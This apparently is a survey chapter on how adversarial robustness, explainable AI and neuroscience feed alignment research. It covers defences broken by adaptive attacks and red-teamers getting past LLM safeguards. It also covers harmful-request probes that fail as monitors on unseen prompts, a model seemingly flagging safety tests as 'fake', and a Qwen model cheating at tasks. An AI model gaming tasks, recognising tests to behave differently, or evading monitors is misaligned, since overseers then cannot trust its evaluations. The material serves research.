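The subfield learned these rules from a series of embarrassing failures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, all of which were claimed to withstand an adversary with full knowledge of the model. Seven seemed strong only because of an effect that made the attacks used in testing fail without making the model much harder to fool. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported.

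The share of new defence papers that included an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but defences continued to fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 recent defences from leading conferences and defeated them all, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for a different defence.

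Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't give a failure rate for the whole literature. Nicholas Carlini worked on both re-evaluations, so they aren't fully independent. But the researchers behind 12 of the 13 defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those behind the other one didn't reply. Drawing on other re-evaluations as well, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from top venues that later failed.

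*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that language model defences that looked robust on a fixed set of tests have repeatedly failed once the evaluator adapted to the defences. A company's own figures for its safeguards are therefore weak evidence until outsiders who know how they work have tried to break the safeguards.

### Safeguards, red-teaming and latent adversarial training

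Red-teaming applies the same kind of search to chatbots and agents. Together, red-teaming and robustness account for about a quarter of the safety papers in the conference counts. UK AISI tests developers' safeguards this way and works with the developers to improve them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found ways past the safeguards of every system they have examined. For requests related to biological misuse, though, experts needed 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier.

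Expert time is a useful measure because it reflects worst-case robustness. But a ratio doesn't show the absolute time required. If the weaker model took an expert 15 minutes, the stronger one would take ten hours, which would stop a casual attacker but hardly slow down a well-funded group. The figure also doesn't apply to all models or all kinds of request. *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, summarises an international scientific review which found that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks.

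Developers also use a form of adversarial training on language models, training them to refuse requests that red-teamers have found to elicit bad behaviour. This doesn't specifically address requests that nobody has found. Latent adversarial training is meant to cover those too. During training, a program changes the numbers passing between the model's layers in the ways that most encourage bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well regardless. Any unknown input that causes misbehaviour has to act through those numbers, so training against changes to them might block it without anyone having to find it.

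*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) studies the method and thanks Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for posts about it written between 2019 and 2022. Christiano had helped scale up learning from human preferences, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the paper's four authors, had helped define the cooperative game between a human and a robot. So some of the ideas in this work came to robustness from alignment research. But robustness researchers had already tried something similar in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's hidden layers. Their results were mixed, partly because some networks responded by making their activations so large that the changes no longer mattered.

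That problem points to a weakness in the latent version. A limit on pixel changes has a clear meaning because a person can check that the picture still looks the same. Nobody can check a limit on changes between layers in a comparable way, so it is harder to say what a model trained this way is robust to.

### Has the subfield's problem become too vague?

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and measure since researchers turned to language models. In image research, the adversary could change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. With a language model, the adversary can type anything, and researchers want to prevent harmful output, which has no formal definition.

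Limits on inputs made sense for pictures because an adversary who turns a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog has changed the right answer, not fooled the classifier. Work on chatbots sets no such limit because a developer who doesn't want a model to explain how to build explosives wants that to hold for every prompt. Without a limit it is very hard to prove that a defence works, which is why certified defences have no close equivalent for chatbots.

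Measurement has also become worse. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a response is harmful. If the defence is a filter that works much like that judge, both will miss the same cases, and the defence can get a nearly perfect score. A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect safety score, so researchers have to measure how useful the model remains, and they have no agreed way to do that. Companies also change their models without saying so, which makes it hard for another team to repeat a test.

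Rando and colleagues consider the objection that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but say that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. UK AISI's measurements of how much expert time an attack takes partly address this, because they track how hard the worst case is to find. But the results depend on who the experts are, and few other groups have the access to repeat the measurements.

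Another objection is that the subfield has only now started on the real problem, since real attackers were never limited to small pixel changes. This is fair, but the limited image problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work, which is a bad sign for the unlimited one. Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether a paper demonstrates a real vulnerability whose harm is obvious or makes measurable progress on a smaller problem with exact rules.

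Outside checks on language model defences may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* expects that many researchers will lack the computing power or incentive to re-test other people's defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a small example, as it had to report one defence without an adaptive test because the test didn't fit the budget.

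### Security or alignment?

One view is that this work is computer security and has little to do with alignment. In a jailbreak, as in a break-in, a person with bad intentions gets past a protection, and the model's own goals may not matter. A model with excellent goals could still be easy to trick. A company could also stop every jailbreak with a good filter while the model behind it kept cheating at its tasks, as the Qwen model in the Countdown experiment did with no attacker involved.

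A jailbreak isn't an alignment failure just because the developer intended the model to refuse and it didn't. By that intent-based definition, a stolen password that let someone change the model's instructions would be an alignment failure too.

Carlini and colleagues give several reasons to study defences. One is to stop real attackers, and another is to find out how a system behaves at its worst, including the rare failures that random tests miss. If a capable adversary searches hard for a failure and can't cause one, that is strong evidence that chance won't cause one either. Adversarial testing is therefore useful even for a system that nobody ever attacks.

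In AI control, the adversary may be the model itself, and researchers have to specify its goals, abilities and knowledge much as they would for a human attacker. They also have more reason to distrust a fixed test set if the model might recognise the tests. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it tested protections against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

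These replies justify the methods better than they justify counting everyone who uses them as an alignment researcher. Research only on whether outsiders can extract forbidden text from a chatbot is mostly security research, while research on what a model would do at its worst, including when the model is the adversary, is alignment research. Neither kind can rule out goal misgeneralisation by itself.

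### Careers

Nicholas Carlini finished his doctorate in 2018, spent seven years at Google Brain and DeepMind, and moved to Anthropic in 2025. In Carlini (2025), *Career Update*, he complained that DeepMind's leadership had made security research harder to publish, and said he would try Anthropic for a year and continue his research on adversarial machine learning there. But MATS's page *Nicholas Carlini* lists his mentoring areas as control, scheming and deception, red-teaming, and model organisms (models deliberately built with a flaw so that researchers can study it), most of which are well outside image classification.

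Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, joined OpenAI in 2023 to lead its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in mid-2024, and he left in May 2026. In October he announced that he was returning to safety work because AI had entered "a different regime" of progress (La Nación, *Prioridad central*, 2026). A census of alignment researchers based on current work would have excluded him in 2025 and probably included him by the end of 2026.

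## What does explainable AI supply?

Explainable AI (XAI) researchers build methods to show why a model made a decision, often for a user or regulator who has to act on it. Alignment researchers have borrowed several of these methods, along with tests that XAI researchers devised after some popular explanation methods proved misleading. XAI has probably contributed more through its methods than through its people, because much of today's interpretability community formed outside it.

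### Feature attribution

An attribution method divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of a photo or the words of a sentence. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this can fail, using a function equivalent to

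$$f(x) = \min(x, 1)$$

The output rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so $x$ should get all the credit. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit.

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance moved to get each input feature's credit. If the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, the average is 0.5, and multiplying by a distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. The credits always add up to the total change in the output.

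Two reasonable methods can still disagree. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by the smaller of two ratings, and an applicant has 1 for income and 3 for savings, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives income all the credit, because income is the smaller rating, and so limits the score, at every point on the straight line from the baseline. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, raises the ratings one at a time in every possible order and averages the results. The score stays at zero until both ratings have risen, so whichever rises last gets the credit, and each ends up with half. The lender is invented, but the numbers come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who thought that preferring one answer to the other was somewhat subjective. The choice of method would probably matter to an applicant who wanted to know which rating to improve.

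Sundararajan and colleagues also struggled to test attribution methods by experiment. When an explanation looked wrong, they couldn't tell whether the method had failed or had correctly described a model that was behaving badly.

### The 2018 sanity checks

Researchers usually display attributions for images as a saliency map, which highlights the important pixels. They often judged a map by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the right object.

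*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of these maps that don't rely on how they look. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting from the output end and working back. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If shuffling doctors' diagnoses among CT scans left the explanations unchanged, they couldn't have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

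Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training.

Integrated gradients was harder to judge. After the researchers randomised many of the network's layers, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive had almost no relation to the original. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradient by the input image. A person looking at the map could easily think it still explained the network's prediction.

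Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random parameters. It suggested that randomising a network may make its function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. The checks are still used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to the maps from its own image classifier.

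### Probing classifiers

Probing looks for information inside a model, while attribution concerns the model's input. A researcher runs sentences through a trained language model, records the numbers at one layer, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to use those numbers to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well, the layer contains information about the property.

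Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews what can go wrong. A score such as 87.8% means little without a comparison, because probes can extract a good deal even from a model with random parameters. A powerful probe may also have memorised its own training data. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed giving each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and subtracting the score on this control task from the score on the real one:

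$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In a hypothetical example, a complex probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a simple linear probe scores 94% and 70%. The complex probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 5 points, compared with 24 for the linear probe, so its higher score on the real task is weaker evidence about the language model.

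A model may also contain information it doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still sometimes learn to predict it from the models' internal numbers. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to change those numbers and see whether the output changes.

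These problems matter for alignment because developers want to use probes as monitors that need little compute, for example to detect harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes were almost perfect on prompts like those in their training data, but missed most of the harmful prompts in datasets they hadn't seen. It raises the possibility that the probes detect surface patterns rather than harm, a weakness that NLP researchers also found in classifiers trained on SNLI.

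### Is attention an explanation?

An attention layer in a language model gives each word a weight. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each word contributes to the next step. They seemed to be a built-in explanation, so researchers often displayed them as a heatmap and took the heavily weighted words to be the reason for the output.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, a common design before transformers. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model that averaged the words together. In one negative review,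 the attention weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but replacing them with weights concentrated on "was" hardly changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence about correlation but not their evidence from replacement weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them.

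Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained models to give similar predictions with "adversarial" attention weights, ones as different as possible from the originals. They then gave several sets of weights to a simpler model that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The adversarial weights also did much worse than the originals on two of the other three datasets, but just as well on the third, about anaemia. Attention therefore carries some information about which words matter, though how much depends on the dataset.

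Part of the disagreement was over the word "explanation", since Wiegreffe and Pinter thought attention could offer one explanation among several. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants to find the most important words should use saliency methods, which are designed for that. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said the debate was unlikely to end soon.

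### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Sarah Wiegreffe later helped write a history of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two communities that studied the insides of language models with little contact, and four ways in which people use the term "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that finds the cause-and-effect steps inside a network that lead from input to output
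- any research on a network's internals
- research by members of one particular community
- all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Induction heads meet the strictest definition of mechanistic interpretability. Given the text "ABABA", these parts of a model locate an earlier "A" and the "B" that followed it, which helps the model predict "B" next. Other cases are harder to classify, such as activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the area, classed the technique as mechanistic but did not class the paper he credited with it that way. Other researchers had used the technique on neural networks two years before that paper.

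The older community developed within NLP. By 2016 its researchers were analysing the grammar that networks had learned, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at NLP conferences.

The other community began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. He has said that he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which were losing credibility because of results like the sanity checks. XAI therefore influenced the new community partly by giving it methods to avoid.

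Some of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched from studying images to studying language. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but other people in NLP were already pursuing similar goals. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the newcomers came from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, often because they feared that language models threatened human survival. The MATS fellowship became one of the main ways they entered the field.

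Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper is the best evidence that the older interpretability field supplied few alignment researchers, but it doesn't count them. It also sorts researchers partly by how they entered the field. Anyone who came in through the alignment community is classed as mechanistic, so some of the difference in origins comes from how the groups were defined.

The two groups have partly merged since 2023, as mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences and many NLP researchers adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe link the label's adoption to grants and to students looking for advisers. An NLP researcher who starts calling the same probing experiments mechanistic interpretability has changed only the label, so the term's popularity is poor evidence that researchers are moving into alignment.

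### The charge of ignored literature

In 2023 several NLP researchers publicly complained that the newcomers were repeating old work. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the review of probing, said one paper on interpreting and controlling language models had not engaged with about five years of research.

Stephen Casper, who led the work on latent adversarial training, made a longer case from inside the alignment community. He said he had often heard colleagues advise junior researchers to start projects rather than read much of the literature. His main example was neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which alignment researchers call polysemantic. They explain these neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Casper traced closely related ideas to a 2012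 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on "entangled" representations, and to 2016 work on word meanings that already used the term "superposition". He argued that using different vocabularies could cause researchers on each side to miss the other's results.

The claim about naming is fairly secure because anyone can check the dates. It is less clear whether the alignment community lost much as a result. Casper conceded that most papers on entanglement study autoencoders, a particular kind of network, though he didn't think this mattered. He also said that the Circuits researchers discussed earlier work much more thoroughly in a later paper. Some readers replied that restating an old problem can be valuable, and others defended the study of toy models because solving simple problems has often led to useful theories.

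There is better evidence that researchers repeated old mistakes. Critics have said that the logit lens, a popular tool for reading a model's provisional prediction at each layer, gives a very incomplete account of what causes the output, as they said earlier of probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly argue that researchers using sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into simpler parts, still need causal tests to confirm what each part does.

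Mechanistic researchers are usually said to ask a different question from researchers in explainable AI. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that attribution methods are meant to explain why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic work tries to explain how it solves a whole class of problems. Someone refused a loan needs the first kind of explanation, and a developer who wants to predict a model's behaviour in new situations needs the second.

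A small transformer learned to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers later found that it used Fourier transforms, a method based on waves. An attribution method could have correctly reported that both input numbers mattered, but that would not have helped anyone find the algorithm.

That answer rebuts the comparison with saliency maps but not the complaint from NLP researchers, who had also been studying what layers and neurons do in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the mechanistic community's goals in language a direct continuation of those researchers' goals.

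A second answer is that the newer work deals with much larger models. This argument was weak when Casper was writing, since by his account circuits research had explained only simple parts of networks. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The argument is therefore stronger now, though Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods are sufficient for the failures that matter most to safety.

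### Why XAI may supply people slowly

Explainable AI and alignment are closely related, but three differences between them may have slowed explainability researchers' move into alignment.

Explainable AI researchers often write for a different audience than alignment researchers do. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention-based explanations increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention fails as an explanation. An explanation that did increase trust might alarm an alignment researcher if the model didn't deserve that trust. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define mechanistic work as aiming mainly at scientific understanding for researchers and developers, not at end users or the public. The difference in aims is well documented, but no study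 seems to have measured whether it has kept anyone from changing fields.

The type of model studied is a weaker reason. Sharkey and colleagues note that much early interpretability work used small or medium-sized models that are easy to interpret, such as decision trees and linear models. Someone who explains a decision tree's credit decisions would have a lot to learn before studying a transformer. But many people had the right technical background and still worked separately. Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests on Inception, a large image network of the kind that inspired the first mechanistic work, and NLP researchers were studying transformers before the Circuits group turned to language.

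The evidence is strongest for a difference in venues. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many NLP researchers didn't know the mechanistic community was growing, while mechanistic researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for lack of interest. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP conferences, and Nanda conceded that they had largely stayed away from specialised NLP conferences. Both sides agree that the separation existed, though this evidence covers only NLP interpretability, not all of XAI. The separation helps more to explain why the two groups made contact late than why researchers chose their careers.

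*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024, and found no similar topic that shrank enough to offset the growth. The field may have grown mostly through newcomers, but researchers may also have left explainable AI for it while new students took their places.

### Careers and joint work

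Some well-known interpretability researchers have links to both traditions. Been Kim co-wrote a 2017 call for a more rigorous science of interpretable machine learning, then the sanity checks a year later while at Google Brain. David Bau of Northeastern University worked on network dissection, an early method for finding what individual parts of a vision network detect, and in 2024 helped run a series of mechanistic interpretability workshops in New England. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard co-wrote a 2021 paper on how researchers can misread what neurons in a language model represent. These researchers seem to have continued their earlier work rather than changed fields, since they have studied the inside of neural networks for years.

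Bau and Wattenberg also co-authored Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review, alongside researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The review includes a caveat that it is a synthesis and that its positions may not be those of any individual author. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey has a similarly mixed author list, including Saphra and other NLP interpretability researchers, Bengio, and a co-author with an Anthropic affiliation. It traces the field's history through probing and the attention dispute, and back to 1960s studies of neural networks. It also uses coloured citations to separate formally published works from those that never went through peer review, which readers still need to know because the literature began partly on blogs.

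## What does computational neuroscience supply?

Computational neuroscientists try to work out what groups of neurons compute, usually from recordings of a tiny fraction of the cells involved. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit, change any of them and run the same input again. Interpretability researchers adopted many of computational neuroscience's experiments and one of its algorithms, sparse coding. In 2026 a theory of consciousness guided a prominent study at Anthropic. Few neuroscientists seem to have moved into interpretability themselves.

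### Experiments that carried over

The simplest experiment measures a tuning curve, which plots how strongly a neuron responds as some property of the stimulus changes. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported cells in a cat's visual cortex that responded best to bars of light at a particular angle. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) compares this with how interpretability researchers collect the inputs that most activate a unit.

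In a lesion study, neuroscientists burn or cool part of a brain and see which abilities disappear. Ablation, the equivalent in an artificial neural network, sets some of the activity to zero. It is exact and reversible, so a researcher can disable one unit, restore it and test the next.

Researchers who study population geometry treat the activity of $n$ neurons at one moment as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A property such as the angle of a bar may correspond to a direction in that space even if no single neuron tracks it.

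Representational similarity analysis compares two systems whose neurons don't match up, such as a monkey's visual cortex and an image classifier. Researchers show both systems the same pictures and measure, for each pair of pictures, how similar each system's two responses are. If both systems respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a car, they organise the pictures in a similar way, though their computations may differ.

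### Superposition

Studying units one at a time often fails because many units respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and Sharkey traces their observations of it to perhaps 1998. He dates the first report of such units in deep artificial networks to 2016, and finds it curious that a fact familiar to neuroscientists caused a crisis in the study of artificial networks.

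The usual explanation is superposition, where features outnumber neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Suppose two neurons represent three features, and each feature gets a direction 120 degrees from the other two. The activity along a feature's direction is a reading of its strength. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If the first and second are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are.

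Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since each of the two neurons here responds to at least two features.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Olshausen and Field developed sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex might represent natural images. The method looks for a set of directions, called a dictionary, that can rebuild every input from a few directions at a time:

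$$\min_{D,\,f}\ \sum_{x}\left(\lVert x - D f(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|\right)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as an image patch, the columns of $D$ are the directions, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that input. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the total size of the feature strengths. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise using long directions and tiny strengths would reduce the penalty.

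The penalty makes the estimated feature strengths slightly too low, an effect called shrinkage. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.2, the method minimises $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$ and gives a strength of 0.9. Penalising the number of active features instead of their strengths would avoid this, but that number changes in whole steps, so ordinary training can't reduce it gradually.

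Sparse coding has to solve a new optimisation problem for every input, which is slow for the billions of words a language model reads. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a single learned calculation:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = D f(x) + c$$

Now $x$ is the activity in one layer of a network and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise the same sum of error and penalty. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis requires.

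In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A year later Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers. This is causal evidence that the label describes what the feature does.

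### The negative results of 2025

The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "the word *short*", with directions at right angles. On the word "short", using both at strength 1 gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single combined direction could reconstruct the same activity at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in 2024 and called them feature absorption. A similar gap in a feature for deception would be much more serious.

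In 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe trained on the model's raw activations was almost perfect, even on types of request missing from its training data. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and the team gave this line of research lower priority. Sharkey felt that this result had pushed the field into a crisis, after earlier problems that included the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature.

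The result is limited because a probe requires a researcher to know what to look for, while much of the appeal of a sparse autoencoder is that it might reveal something nobody thought to test. Plain probes have also failed badly on unfamiliar prompts in other work. But if a method finds thousands of interpretable features and still loses to a simpler one on a practical task, the extra effort needs justification, and hand-picked examples can easily make features seem interpretable.

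### The global workspace study

The brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, most of them outside awareness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar workspace in Claude models. They took no position on whether a model has experiences.

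They started from the idea that people can usually report what they are conscious of, and looked for activity that makes a model likely to produce a particular word. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the layer's activity at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activity at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects peculiar to one text. Combined with the model's fixed rule for turning last-layer activity into word scores, this gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens.

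The theory predicts that the same representations should serve report, reasoning and many other tasks. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping France for China could change the capital, language and continent the model gave, but only 76 of 192 swaps across various subjects worked, or 101 at double strength.

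The theory also predicts that automatic processing bypasses the workspace. After a swap, the model named the language of a Spanish passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The researchers then ran a version of a lesion study, removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification barely changed. They also compared layers with a form of representational similarity analysis, which divided the model into an early third, a long middle block and a short final one. The workspace-like behaviour appeared only in the middle block.

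Anthropic invited outside commentary on the study. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, who include two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, saw many parallels with the theory in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They also suggested experiments used on human subjects. In one, the model read a passage that implied France and had to name a different country. Removing the France direction from the early workspace layers made the model name France by mistake about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked.

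The differences are also large. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. The lens showed about 25 directions active at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea.

Some of the agreement with the theory may come from the method. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens's averaging favours directions with large effects that are consistent across contexts. This consistency is also part of the evidence for a shared workspace, so the lens may have selected for some of what the researchers later found. This selection wouldn't explain the Spanish result, because the same direction mattered for one task but not another.

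Neel Nanda, who wrote a separate piece for the same collection, reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, though some effects were weaker. He was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory, but had no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace and called that the least interesting claim. He compared the lens to sparse autoencoders, which he considers useful but limited, and expects it to be better for finding possible explanations of strange behaviour than for confirming them. For alignment, the theory may matter mainly because it helped researchers choose which experiments to run.

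Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during safety tests when the model's output didn't mention them. They don't claim the lens is enough to monitor a model, since well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the workspace, as fluent Spanish did.

### The microprocessor objection

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated an old computer chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded every transistor. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that only one game needed. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation that isn't specific to any game, though a neuroscientist might conclude that some were Donkey Kong transistors. Some transistors also had tuning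 curves for the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The methods found real patterns in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

The objection means that a weak method stays weak even with complete recordings. It applies most directly to ablation, because breaking a part shows only that something depended on it. Swapping spider for ant is a stricter test, because the researchers had to predict a specific new answer and the model could have given a different one. Even so, a successful swap shows which information the model used but doesn't show how it worked out the number of legs.

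### Should interpretability inherit neuroscience's assumptions?

Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with simple networks. He considers this unfortunate because computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress in understanding brains, which he blames mainly on how hard they are to study.

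In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai agreed about the lack of progress but thought the framework itself was wrong. As weak evidence, he pointed out that researchers have been able to experiment easily on language models for several years and still haven't got very far with neuroscience's approach. Sharkey replied that they might lack the right framework, but that slow progress on brains is no reason to expect the right one to be far from current ideas.

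Sharkey's own alternative, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into parts that each do one job. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to remove it without changing the output on texts that don't need that fact. Sharkey suspects that neuroscientists concentrated on activity partly because the strengths of biological synapses are hard to measure. Interpretability researchers can read every weight, so they have less reason to focus on activity.

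Shai doubted that this was a real departure, and rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with activity in place of weights to make the point. Sharkey answered that he hadn't called the method a new paradigm, and he concedes in his post that it doesn't yet scale well. The workspace study came out a year later and somewhat supports Sharkey on the larger question, since fairly conventional neuroscience ideas led to predictions that partly held up in another company's model. Shai could reply that the study still describes what a model represents more than how it computes.

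### Proposals beyond interpretability

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) see the brain as a possible model for safe AI as well as a source of laboratory methods. Their roadmap covers seven proposals besides interpretability.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Model a sensory system, find what makes it robust and build that into AI | Robustness |
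| Embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behaviour, then run them in virtual bodies | Simulating a mind |
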